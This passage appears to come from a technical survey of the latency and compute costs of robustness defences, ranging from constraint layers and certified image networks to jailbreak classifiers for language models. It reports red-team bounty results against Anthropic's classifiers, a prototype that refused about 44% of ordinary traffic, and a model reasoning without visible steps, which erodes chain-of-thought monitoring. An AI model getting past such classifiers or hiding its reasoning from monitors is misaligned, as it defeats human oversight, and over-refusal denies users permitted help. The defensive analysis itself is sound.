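Correcting every output guarantees the rule, but when the rule forbids certain labels from occurring together, each correction is an NP-hard problem. These corrections made inference up to 2^13 (8,192) times slower than the plain network. At that ratio, a network that took 0.01 ms per input would need 82 ms, more than two frames of the 30-frame-per-second camera. SMLE took about twice as long as the plain network, however hard the rule was.

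Even if its running time doubled, the camera's detector would take 20 ms instead of 10, within its 30 ms limit. The relative overhead would probably be smaller for a large image network, because much of the measured slowdown may come from the fixed delay of starting extra operations. The networks in the timing test had at most 83 neurons in any layer, and their limits were constants, so clipping took very little arithmetic.

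SMLE was slightly less accurate than the alternatives overall, though close to them in most cases. Its training can also fail to remove every counterexample, which leaves the network without a guarantee. This didn't happen to any of the networks in the study, but the tasks were small.

### Blending predictors that obey the rule

Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, describe a design that obeys its rules even before training. For the braking rule it needs two predictors. One is unrestricted, and the other has an output layer that can only produce commands of 0.5 or more. The final command is

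s · (unrestricted command) + (1 − s) · (restricted command),

where s is 0 whenever an obstacle is less than 10 metres away and rises towards 1 as the distance grows. If s is 0.3 and the two commands are 0.1 and 0.8, the result is 0.59. Closer than 10 metres, only the restricted predictor counts. The rule holds for any weights, so training can change them freely.

With several rules, the design needs one predictor for each combination of rules that can apply at once, so ten rules that overlap in every possible way would need 1,024 predictors. Mell and colleagues expect most combinations to be impossible in real applications, and the predictors can share their early layers. The permitted outputs must also form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of permitted outputs is also permitted.

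One test of the design used a simplified aircraft collision-avoidance system. The rule was never to issue advice that would leave the aircraft without a safe manoeuvre later. Ordinary networks broke it on 0.22% and 0.20% of inputs in two datasets, and the safe predictors never did. The safe predictors were 96.69% accurate on the first dataset, against 96.87% for the ordinary network, and 94.78% accurate on the second, against 93.89%. The guarantee therefore caused almost no loss of accuracy in this test.

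### Projecting the output onto the permitted region

Projection layers take the output of an ordinary network and move it to a nearby point that obeys the rule. For a single linear rule, a · y ≤ b, the permitted outputs form a half-plane (or its equivalent in more dimensions). The nearest permitted output is

y − a · max(0, a · y − b) / ‖a‖².

Suppose a network forecasts two values, and the second may exceed the first by at most 0.5. Then a is (−1, 1) and b is 0.5. If the forecasts are 1.0 and 1.9, the gap is 0.9, which is 0.4 too large. Dividing 0.4 by ‖a‖², which is 2, gives 0.2, so the formula raises the first forecast and lowers the second by that amount. The corrected forecasts are 1.2 and 1.7, with a gap of 0.5. The correction takes only a few arithmetic operations.

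Several rules are harder to satisfy together, because correcting one violation can cause another. For example, a third forecast of 2.3 might be allowed to exceed the second by at most 0.5. Lowering the second forecast from 1.9 to 1.7 to correct a different violation would widen the gap from 0.4 to 0.6, breaking that limit.

*HardNet* (2024) presents a layer that avoids this problem for linear rules. Bae, Roh and Choi (2025), in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, give its formula, which for upper limits is

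y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹ · v.

Each row of the matrix A describes one rule, and v lists the violations, with a zero for every rule that already holds. The layer corrects the violated rules while keeping the values of the others unchanged. In the example, the layer outputs about 1.27, 1.77 and 2.17, so the first gap shrinks to 0.5 and the second stays at 0.4.

An orthogonal projection would instead give the nearest permitted output, which is 1.23, 1.73 and 2.23. Orthogonal projection onto a convex set also never increases the distance between two outputs. HardNet's correction can multiply that distance by up to 1.15 in this example, which would weaken a Lipschitz certificate of the network's robustness.

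HardNet's formula works only if the rules are independent, so there can be no more rules than outputs. *CAffNet* (2026) removes this limit by projecting onto subsets of the rules. Both layers preserve universal approximation, meaning a large enough network can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function that obeys the rules.

### Moving towards a safe point

*Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) describes a layer that uses an anchor, a point known to be well inside the permitted region. If the network's output lies outside the region, the layer finds where the straight line from the anchor to the output crosses the boundary. It then places the final output slightly inwards of that crossing, which keeps it strictly inside the region.

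In the earlier example of two forecasts, with an anchor at (1.5, 1.5), the line from the anchor to (1.0, 1.9) crosses the boundary at about (1.22, 1.72). If the layer goes 90% of the way from the anchor to that crossing, it outputs (1.25, 1.70), a gap of 0.45 between the forecasts.

The boundary has a closed-form formula for linear inequalities and balls. Other convex regions need a search along one line. Rules that change with the input may also need a new anchor each time, which increases run time.

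The inward step helps training because it avoids a problem with orthogonal projection, which sends many different raw outputs to the same point on the boundary, so the optimiser loses information about how to improve them. But the layer also moves outputs that already obey the rule, so engineers have to train the network with the layer in place and can't just add it to a finished network.

### Repeated corrections

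More complicated rules usually need several corrections in a row. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) handles convex rules by splitting them into two sets that are each easy to project onto, one containing the equalities and the other containing simple bounds. The layer alternates between the two for a fixed number of iterations. The equalities hold after every iteration, but the inequalities hold exactly only in the limit of infinitely many iterations, so a small violation can remain.

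A nonlinear rule has a curved boundary. *ENFORCE* (Lastrucci and Schweidtmann, 2025) replaces the curve with its tangent at the current output, projects the output onto that tangent and repeats. For example, if a network's two outputs must lie on a circle of radius 1 and it gives (1.2, 0), the first step moves the point to (1.0167, 0) and the second to (1.0001, 0). The violation shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. If the network gives (0, 0), the method fails because the slope of the circle's equation is zero there.

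ENFORCE's guarantee is local, meaning it holds only if the raw output is close enough to a permitted one. An attacker could look for inputs that push the raw output too far from any permitted output. Equalities that are linear in the output are an exception, since one step satisfies them exactly.

In *HardNet++*, Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) add damping to a similar procedure, which shortens the steps and lets the output move in directions that HardNet would block. They prove that the violation shrinks towards zero if the rules are smooth enough, a permitted output exists, and a further condition prevents the search from stalling. In a test on steering a vehicle round an obstacle, they used 500 iterations. The obstacle rule required a quantity to be at least 1, and the worst result fell short by 0.0057. The worst violation of the equations of motion was 0.058.

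### How long the corrections take

The table gives measured times per inference. Where an entry has two figures, they are for two tasks or problem sizes. The times come from different machines, except that Schneider and Kuhn timed both HardNet and their own layer.

| Layer | Rules | Calculation | How exactly the rules hold | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardNet | Linear, no more rows than outputs | Formula | Exactly | 6.87 and 13.57 ms, in an adapted version |
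| Soft-radial projection | Convex | Formula or one-dimensional search | Exactly, with a margin | 0.76 and 0.89 ms |
| Πnet | Convex | Iterative | Equalities exactly, inequalities to a tolerance | 5.6 and 6.3 ms |
| ENFORCE | Nonlinear | Iterative, or one step for equalities linear in the output | To a tolerance, or exactly in the one-step case | 6 ms added per batch of 1,000 |
| HardNet++ | Nonlinear | Iterative | To a tolerance | Not reported |

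HardNet's times are probably much longer than its formula alone would take. In the first task, a network divided money among 11 assets with a cap on each. The 11 caps and the requirement that the shares add up to 1 make 12 constraints on 11 outputs, one more than HardNet allows. Schneider and Kuhn therefore tested an adapted version with an extra correction step.

The same network with a softmax output, which makes the shares add up to 1 but ignores the caps, took 0.34 ms, so soft-radial projection added about 0.4 ms. RAYEN, an earlier layer that stops at the boundary, took 0.68 ms and gave worse investment results than soft-radial projection. In a second task, sending vehicles to 150 city zones, soft-radial projection and RAYEN did equally well.

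Πnet's times are medians for problems with 100 and 1,000 outputs on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. A conventional solver took 33 ms on the smaller problems and 10.2 seconds on the larger ones. DC3, which Priya Donti and colleagues published in 2021, took less than 2 ms, but on the larger problems it broke the rules by too much for practical use.

Soft-radial projection and Πnet would both fit in the camera's spare 20 ms. ENFORCE's 6 ms is a throughput figure, so its single-frame latency is uncertain. Its number of steps also depends on the input, and an attacker could look for frames that need the maximum number, so the deadline calculation has to use that maximum. HardNet++ would fit only if each of its 500 iterations took 0.04 ms or less.

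A tolerance is often acceptable for inequalities, because engineers can tighten the rule in advance. If the forecast gap must not exceed 0.5 and the remaining violation is at most 0.001, they can set the layer's limit at 0.499. But a layer that stops after a fixed number of iterations may not reach its tolerance on every input. The system can test the final output against the rule and use its fallback if the output fails, so every output it accepts is guaranteed to obey the rule exactly. This test usually takes far less time than the correction.

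### Rules about combinations of labels

Labels are discrete (a light is either red or green), so they can't be moved gradually into a permitted region. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) handles logical rules with a layer that chooses one label at a time in a fixed order, each time picking the most probable value that the rules still allow. Before the network goes into use, a program works out which early choices would leave a later label with no permitted value and excludes them. This preparation replaces the solver that made correcting each output so slow in the SMLE comparison.

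When finding paths across 30-by-30 grids, CASPER produced a valid path every time. Approximate methods did so less than 7% of the time, and other exact methods timed out. On Sudoku, CASPER got only 66% of boards completely right, even though the layer enforces the rules.

Choosing labels in order can also give a less likely answer than a solver would. Suppose the camera sees the signals for two crossing roads, each either red or green, and the rule is that they can't both be green. The network gives the first signal a 60% chance of being green and the second a 70% chance. CASPER would label the first signal green and then have to label the second red. If the two predictions are treated as independent, that combination has a probability of 18%, while red for the first and green for the second has 28%. Both combinations obey the rule, but if the first signal is really red, the car may drive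 through it.

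## What delay do run-time defences add to language models?

A rule such as "never report two green lights" is simple enough to build into a network. But a language model's most important rules concern meaning, such as not helping anyone make a chemical weapon, and no formula separates permitted texts from forbidden ones. Developers therefore mostly screen the model's inputs and outputs with other classifiers, which come without a certificate. Existing certificates for text cover only limited edits.

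A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a defence can delay the first token, slow the later ones, or do both. The examples below assume a model that produces a token every 20 ms.

### Counting edits

The L2 and L-infinity norms compare two lists of the same length, number by number. Deleting the first letter of "stop" gives "top", which has a different letter in every position, although a reader sees one small change. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that researchers instead use the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. For example, "stop" is one edit from "top" and two from "tops".

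The number of edits is only a rough measure of how much the meaning changes. Replacing "not" with "now" in "the film is not good" takes one edit and reverses the correct answer, while a paraphrase can take dozens of edits and keep the meaning.

Interval bound propagation handles edits poorly, as Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. It needs a fixed-length input, which rules out insertions and deletions. Even with replacements alone, any character might change, so the interval at every position has to cover the whole alphabet, and the resulting box contains every text of that length. A 2019 method avoids this by running part of the network separately on each possible replacement. Certifying a single edit to a 200-character text with an alphabet of 60 then takes 200 × 59 = 11,800 passes through that part of the network.

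### A certificate from one pass

LipsLev, proposed by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, needs one forward pass and also covers insertions and deletions. It applies the margin certificate of Lipschitz-bounded networks to edits. If one edit can change the winning class's lead over another class by at most G, the certified number of edits is that lead divided by G, rounded down. With a lead of 2.6 and G = 1, two edits leave a lead of at least 0.6, but three could reverse it.

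G is a product of three factors:

1. The network turns each character into a list of numbers, its embedding. Inserting or deleting a character changes the sequence by at most the length of the longest embedding, and replacing one changes it by at most the largest distance between two embeddings. The larger of these two limits is the first factor.
2. Each convolutional layer can magnify the change by at most the sum of the norms of its filter's weight matrices, one for each position the filter covers. The second factor multiplies these sums over all the layers.
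3. The last layer contributes the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

During training, the program divides each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps G at or below 1.

On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, LipsLev certified 38.80% of texts against one edit and 13.93% against two. Verification was four to seven orders of magnitude faster than with earlier methods, so speed is no obstacle, but most articles have no certificate against even one typing error. The proof also covers only convolutional classifiers, whereas current language models are transformers, whose standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant.

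### Checking shortened copies of a prompt

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model answer a request that its developer wants it to refuse. The attacker may add a long string to a forbidden request, which amounts to far more than two edits. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) presents a defence called erase-and-check. It deletes tokens from the incoming prompt in many ways, runs a safety filter on the original and every shortened copy, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

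The proof is short. Suppose the filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker adds up to d tokens to it. One of the shortened copies is then exactly the original request, so the filter flags it again. The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For an incoming prompt of 100 tokens, the counts are:

| Position of the added tokens | Checks for up to 3 added tokens | Checks for up to 20 added tokens |
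|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 298 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 166,751 | More than 10²⁰ |

If each check takes 10 ms and the checks run one after another, 21 checks delay the first token by about 0.2 seconds, and 1,811 checks delay it by about 18 seconds. The paper names running time as the method's main limitation.

More checks also cause more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its errors on the copies were independent, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure would be lower because the copies resemble each other, but the paper reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the method erases more tokens. The guarantee also covers only added tokens, so it doesn't apply if an attacker rewords the request or finds one that the filter misses even without added tokens.

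### Screening the prompt and the answer

The defences that companies run on their products have no such guarantee, and the evidence for them comes from paying people to attack them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The developers use language models to generate training examples from that list, then train two more language models on those examples as classifiers. One checks the prompt. The other rescores the answer after every token, and the system stops the answer as soon as the score passes a threshold.

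Scoring each token lets the user start reading before the answer is complete, but the defence then depends on stopping the answer promptly. Because of a software error, some testers received up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, or 2.6 seconds of text at 20 ms a token.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. The testers tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all questions in a field. Over an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

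A later version with smaller classifiers added 23.7% to the computation and 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It blocked over 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The 3,000 hours of human testing did not cover this version, although the two are often reported together.

The 23.7% figure is extra computation, estimated from the cost per token, not extra delay. Users may notice no delay if the classifiers run on separate hardware while the model generates text. If the same chip ran the model and the classifiers in turn, each token would take about 25 ms instead of 20 ms.

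### Reading the model's own activations

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computation and fixed a weakness of the 2025 design. Some harmful answers look harmless to a classifier that isn't given the prompt, so the new design uses an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt and checks tokens in batches. If a system held back each batch of 16 tokens until it was checked, the first token would arrive about 0.3 seconds late. Showing tokens immediately avoids that delay, but lets the user see some text before the classifier flags it.

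The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the pair of classifiers it replaced. A linear probe needs far less, because it uses activations that the language model has already computed. At each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · a + b,

where a is the list of activations from all layers. A running average of the scores keeps one unusual token from triggering a flag. For a model of 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues put the probe at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

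Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, which makes the probe awkward to train. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless sentences and diverge later. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm on those shared sentences. The training program instead weights each position in proportion to exp(score). If one position scores −4 and another scores 3, the higher-scoring one gets 99.9% of the weight, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless without a penalty.

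The probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks when tested on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier jailbreak attempts. It did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging their scores worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

### Passing on only the doubtful cases

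A cascade runs a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on what the cheap check flags. Its average cost is

c₁ + q · c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the cheap and expensive checks and q is the share of traffic passed on. In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tried first, a small classifier cost a third as much as a large one and passed on about 10% of exchanges. The average was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the large classifier's cost. With a probe as the cheap check, c₁ is almost zero and q was about 5.5%, so the average falls to 0.055, an eighth of the earlier figure.

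The low-compute first check can raise many false alarms because a flag only triggers another check. In the final system, it sent about 110 exchanges to the large classifier for every one the system refused. But it has to miss very little, because the large classifier checks only flagged exchanges.

| System | Computation, relative to separate classifiers | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts |
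|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that gets a model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The final system would add less than 1% to the model's computation if separate classifiers still added about 23.7%. This estimate is rough because the 2025 and 2026 tests used different models.

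The cascades account for only part of the saving. Replacing the exchange classifier with the two-classifier cascade cut computation by a factor of 5.4, but a newer model and better software had already cut it by a factor of three. The refusal rate needs similar care because Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, while their own rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

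The table gives good evidence that the final system needs far less compute than its predecessors without being much easier to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would find one or none about half the time by chance. Experts working outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for that cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

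An attack that gets past a classifier can also make the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one kind of attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues worried about this gap because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

An attacker can try to make every request look doubtful, so a system with a deadline has to allow time for both checks.

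### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

A system can pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking and biology skills that Anthropic launched in June 2026. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. An outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

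A forced flag does less harm here than to the camera because the user still gets an answer from a capable model, which makes it easier to set a cautious threshold. Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless, including almost all biology questions at launch.

One later update raised the error rate and another lowered it. After researchers at Amazon reported a way round the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. In August, a retrained biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by then was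 Opus 5. Both updates took weeks and changed a separate classifier, so the main model did not need retraining.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps take more time. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer while under attack. The models became more robust to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacker's success rate fell towards zero. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks, and the extra reasoning was not tailored to any attack. The paper also reports important exceptions where more reasoning did not help.

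*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) tested open-source reasoning models and found that longer reasoning improved robustness or left it unchanged when only the final answer counted, but reduced it in all three settings tested when the attacker could also see the intermediate steps. This is plausible because longer reasoning has more steps that could contain something the attacker wants. If each step had an independent 1% chance of containing it, the chance that at least one step did would be about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred.

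Longer reasoning also can't restore information that an earlier part of the system has lost. In an experiment from *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), Claude classified attacked images from descriptions written by LLaVA-v1.5, a vision model without robust training. Giving Claude a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens did not make it more robust, presumably because the descriptions were already wrong. Vision-language models with adversarial training withstood the attacks better than the reasoning models.

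Reasoning can also cause a long delay. At 20 ms a token, generating the full 16,000 tokens would take more than five minutes, while a probe's calculation adds almost no time per token.

Developers also use a model's written reasoning to watch for misbehaviour by the model itself, but this reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic has therefore put more work into monitors that inspect activations, including tools that translate activations into text. It already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but its interpretability team judges them not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

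## When is it cheaper to pay in training than at every input?

Most run-time defences for images take far more compute than a language model's probe, and they have to run again on every frame. Whether robust training uses less compute overall depends mainly on how many inputs the system will process.

### The break-even point

The total cost of a defence is

T + N · c,

where T is the cost of training, N the number of inputs and c the cost per input. If method A costs more to train and method B costs more per input, their totals are equal when

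N = (T_A − T_B) / (c_B − c_A).

Beyond that number of inputs, A is cheaper.

Suppose robust training takes 1,000 GPU-hours more than ordinary training (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Suppose a purifier instead adds 0.1 seconds of GPU time per input, about what the one-step purifier OSCP needs for an ImageNet photograph. A thousand hours is 3.6 million seconds, so the purifier would use the same extra GPU time after 36 million inputs. One camera at 30 frames a second reaches that number in about 14 days, and a fleet of 1,000 cameras in 20 minutes. A hospital that classifies 500 scans a day would need almost 200 years, so it should purify each scan instead.

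The operator has to repeat robust training for every new version of the network, so the comparison depends on how often the network is retrained. A single camera produces about 18 million frames a week. If engineers retrain the network weekly, the purifier uses less compute than robust training for one camera and about the same amount for two.

The total GPU time doesn't show whether a defence meets the deadline. At 30 frames a second, the purifier needs three seconds of GPU time for every second of video, so three GPUs could keep up with the camera. But each answer would still arrive at least 100 ms after its frame, missing the 33 ms deadline no matter how few frames there are.

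The comparison also assumes that both methods protect equally well. At the speeds that Arce and colleagues measured on MNIST, 100,000 steps of robust training would save as much time as they took after about 90 images. But under a 50-step PGD attack at an L2 radius of 2, the better run-time defence was 81% accurate and the best training-time defence 70%. On clean images, the run-time defence was 89% accurate and the training-time defence 97%. The 81% may be too high, because purifiers have often done worse under stronger attacks.

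### Two certificates for the same street scenes

Few studies time different kinds of certificate on the same hardware. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) does this on an A100 GPU for networks that label every pixel. The images are 1,024-by-1,024-pixel street photographs from the Cityscapes dataset.

Their Lipschitz-bounded network gives each pixel its own certified radius, using the margin between its two highest scores. An attacker has only one perturbation to spend on the whole picture, so changing n labels requires

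R₁² + R₂² + … + Rₙ² ≤ ε²,

where the R's are the radii of those pixels. Suppose four pixels have radii of 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.08, and the attacker's limit is 0.1. Each pixel on its own is within reach. But the squares of the two smallest radii add up to 0.0061 and those of the three smallest to 0.0110, which is above the limit of 0.01. At most two labels can therefore change. For a whole picture, the program sorts the pixels by radius and adds up the squares until it reaches the limit.

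Massena and colleagues compared this with SegCertify, a form of randomized smoothing for segmentation, run on an unconstrained network of the same general design. Certified pixel accuracy is the share of pixels guaranteed to keep a correct label.

| L2 radius | Method | Passes | Time per image | Certified pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | About 0.1 s | 81.80% |
| 0.1 | Smoothing, σ = 0.3 | 60 | 59.8 s | 53.48% |
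| 0.1 | Smoothing, σ = 0.2 | 80 | 62.1 s | 83.13% |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 1 | About 0.1 s | 77.34% |
| 0.17 | Smoothing, σ = 0.4 | 60 | 60.3 s | 38.91% |
| 0.17 | Smoothing, σ = 0.2 | 120 | 63.3 s | 84.84% |

Smoothing beat the Lipschitz network at both radii but took about 600 times as long. It also identifies which pixels will keep their labels, with a 0.1% chance of error for the whole picture. The Lipschitz bound has no such chance of error, but the figure in the table limits only how many labels can change, not which ones.

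Smoothing's accuracy jumps between 60 and 120 passes because more passes allow weaker noise, which reduces the network's accuracy less. To keep the error rate for about a million pixels at 0.1%, the strictest test on a single pixel can allow an error rate of only about one in a billion. At radius 0.17 with σ = 0.2, that takes at least 95 unanimous votes. With only 60 votes, the noise has to be stronger to certify anything.

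The factor of 600 probably overstates the gap. Going from 60 to 120 passes added only three seconds, so the statistical tests for individual pixels seem to take most of the minute. A faster implementation of those tests might reduce the factor to about the number of passes, 80 to 120, which would still mean several seconds per image.

In a second experiment, Massena and colleagues ran both certificates on the same Lipschitz network, using 128-by-128-pixel pet photographs. Smoothing needed more than 1,000 passes to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz bound at radius 0.1, and took about 2,000 times as long. Smoothing's advantage on street scenes therefore seems to come largely from being able to use an unconstrained network.

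The Lipschitz network is not ready for the camera either. Massena and colleagues describe it as compatible with real-time use, but 0.1 seconds is three frames. The radius is also tiny, since changing 650 of the picture's 3.1 million numbers by one brightness step reaches an L2 distance of 0.1. Pixel accuracy mostly reflects large areas such as road and sky. For the "person" class, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 47% on clean images, but the guaranteed overlap at radius 0.1 was 3.8%. A real attack might do less damage, but the certificate doesn't rule out a drop that large.

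On the pet photographs, Lipschitz training took 2.36 times as long as ordinary training with 30 images per batch, and 1.09 times as long with 100. The ratio falls with larger batches because the program converts the weights once per update, however many images the update uses. If ordinary training took 100 GPU-hours, the higher ratio would add 136 GPU-hours. At 62 seconds per image, smoothing would take that long to process about 7,900 images, or less than five minutes of video.

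### Fixed bounds against local bounds

In TinyImageNet timings by Araujo and colleagues, the largest SLL network, which has a fixed Lipschitz constant, was about 300 times as fast as the method that computes local bounds. Both give deterministic certificates.

The two methods certified almost the same share of images at an L2 radius of 36/255, 23.2% for SLL and 23.4% for local bounds. At 108/255, SLL certified 12.0% and local bounds 6.1%. These SLL figures predate the correction to the code, which came with new results only for the CIFAR datasets. Local bounds had higher accuracy on clean images, 36.9% against 32.1%.

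SLL ran faster than the local-bound method but took longer to train. On CIFAR-10, one pass through the training data took 105 seconds for the largest SLL network and 8 seconds for the local-bound method, whose network was about a hundredth of the size. If both needed 1,000 passes, SLL would take 27 hours longer to train. At the TinyImageNet speeds, it would make up that time after about 400,000 images, or less than four hours of video. This estimate is rough because it combines training times from CIFAR-10 with run times from TinyImageNet.

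### What smoothing's extra passes buy

Hu and colleagues argue that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical systems because it needs thousands of passes per image and can certify an input wrongly, but they don't time it. The risk of wrong certification is the weaker objection, since lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of unanimous votes needed for a given radius. The number of passes is harder to overcome, and has limited most published tests of smoothing to 1,000 images or fewer.

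Those passes allow much higher certified accuracy, though. At an L2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt network certified 22.4% of images with one pass per image. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% at that radius with a much smaller network and 100,000 votes per image. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model in front of a large image classifier and certified about 54%, although Zargarbashi and colleagues certified fewer images with a similar combination, even at a smaller radius.

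A single forward pass is, as Brau and colleagues note, the least computation currently known to provide a robustness guarantee, but on ImageNet using a Lipschitz network this way also reduces accuracy. Smoothing is probably the better choice for an archive of photographs with no deadline. For the camera, only the Lipschitz network, of the two methods, could certify a useful radius in time.

### Why adversarial training costs nine times as much

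Adversarial training adds nothing to the run time, so all the computation it adds is in T. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures the computation in one training step in forward passes. An ordinary step takes about three: one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass, which computes gradients for both the weights and the values inside the network.

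Their adversarial step uses a ten-step attack and a loss called TRADES, which compares the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images:

1. One forward pass on the clean image gives the attack its reference point.
2. Each of the ten attack steps costs about two passes, one forward and one backward. The backward pass is cheaper here because the attack needs no gradients for the weights. This makes 20.
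3. Computing the loss takes two forward passes, one for each version of the image.
4. The backward pass for the weights covers both versions, so it costs about four.

The total is 27, nine times the total for an ordinary step. If ordinary training takes 125 GPU-hours, adversarial training takes 1,125, and the difference is the 1,000 extra hours in the break-even example.

Training against weaker attacks takes less computation but can leave the network less robust. With one attack step and an ordinary loss, a training step takes about five passes, compared with 23 for ten attack steps. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested a small network on CIFAR-10 with FreeAT, a method that reuses the gradients of ordinary training for its attack. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, FreeAT reached 40.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared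 with 46.95% for ten-step training. At 16/255, FreeAT fell to 0% and ten-step training fell to 22.29%.

Other fast methods do better. On the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, the one-step method N-FGSM came within about one percentage point of ten-step training in accuracy under attack at both 8/255 and 16/255, but it also fell to 0% at 32/255. Engineers who train with a faster, weaker attack therefore need to test the finished network with a much stronger one, at the radius they want to defend against.

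### How robustness grows with computation

Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks on CIFAR-10 to find out how much robustness more computation buys. They fitted the loss with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is here the number of parameters and D the number of training images. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Most of the images came from diffusion models and similar generators, and B and E depend on how closely those images resemble real ones.

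The computation needed for training is proportional to N · D, where N is the size of the network and D is the number of training images. According to the formula, if the generated images are good, N and D should grow at about the same rate, so with four times the computation, the network should be twice as large and trained on twice as many images. Extra images help less when they are poor, so more of the added computation should then go towards enlarging the network.

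By this measure, the previous record holder was too large for its training budget. It had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training budget to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images and got 71.59%. The smaller network also needs less than a third of the computation per input.

Training a smaller network than the formula recommends can reduce total computation. According to the fitted curve, a network half the size reaches the same loss with 2.2 times as many images and only about 10% more training computation. Suppose the recommended network takes 10,000 GPU-hours to train and 10 ms per frame, and the smaller one takes 5 ms per frame. The smaller network makes up for its extra 1,000 hours of training after 720 million frames, which takes about nine months for one camera but less than seven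 hours for a fleet of 1,000. It also leaves each camera 5 ms more per frame for a run-time check, which may matter more than the total computation.

### The ceiling at 90%

The best network in the study, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated data. The best network took a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, while getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 data-centre GPUs.

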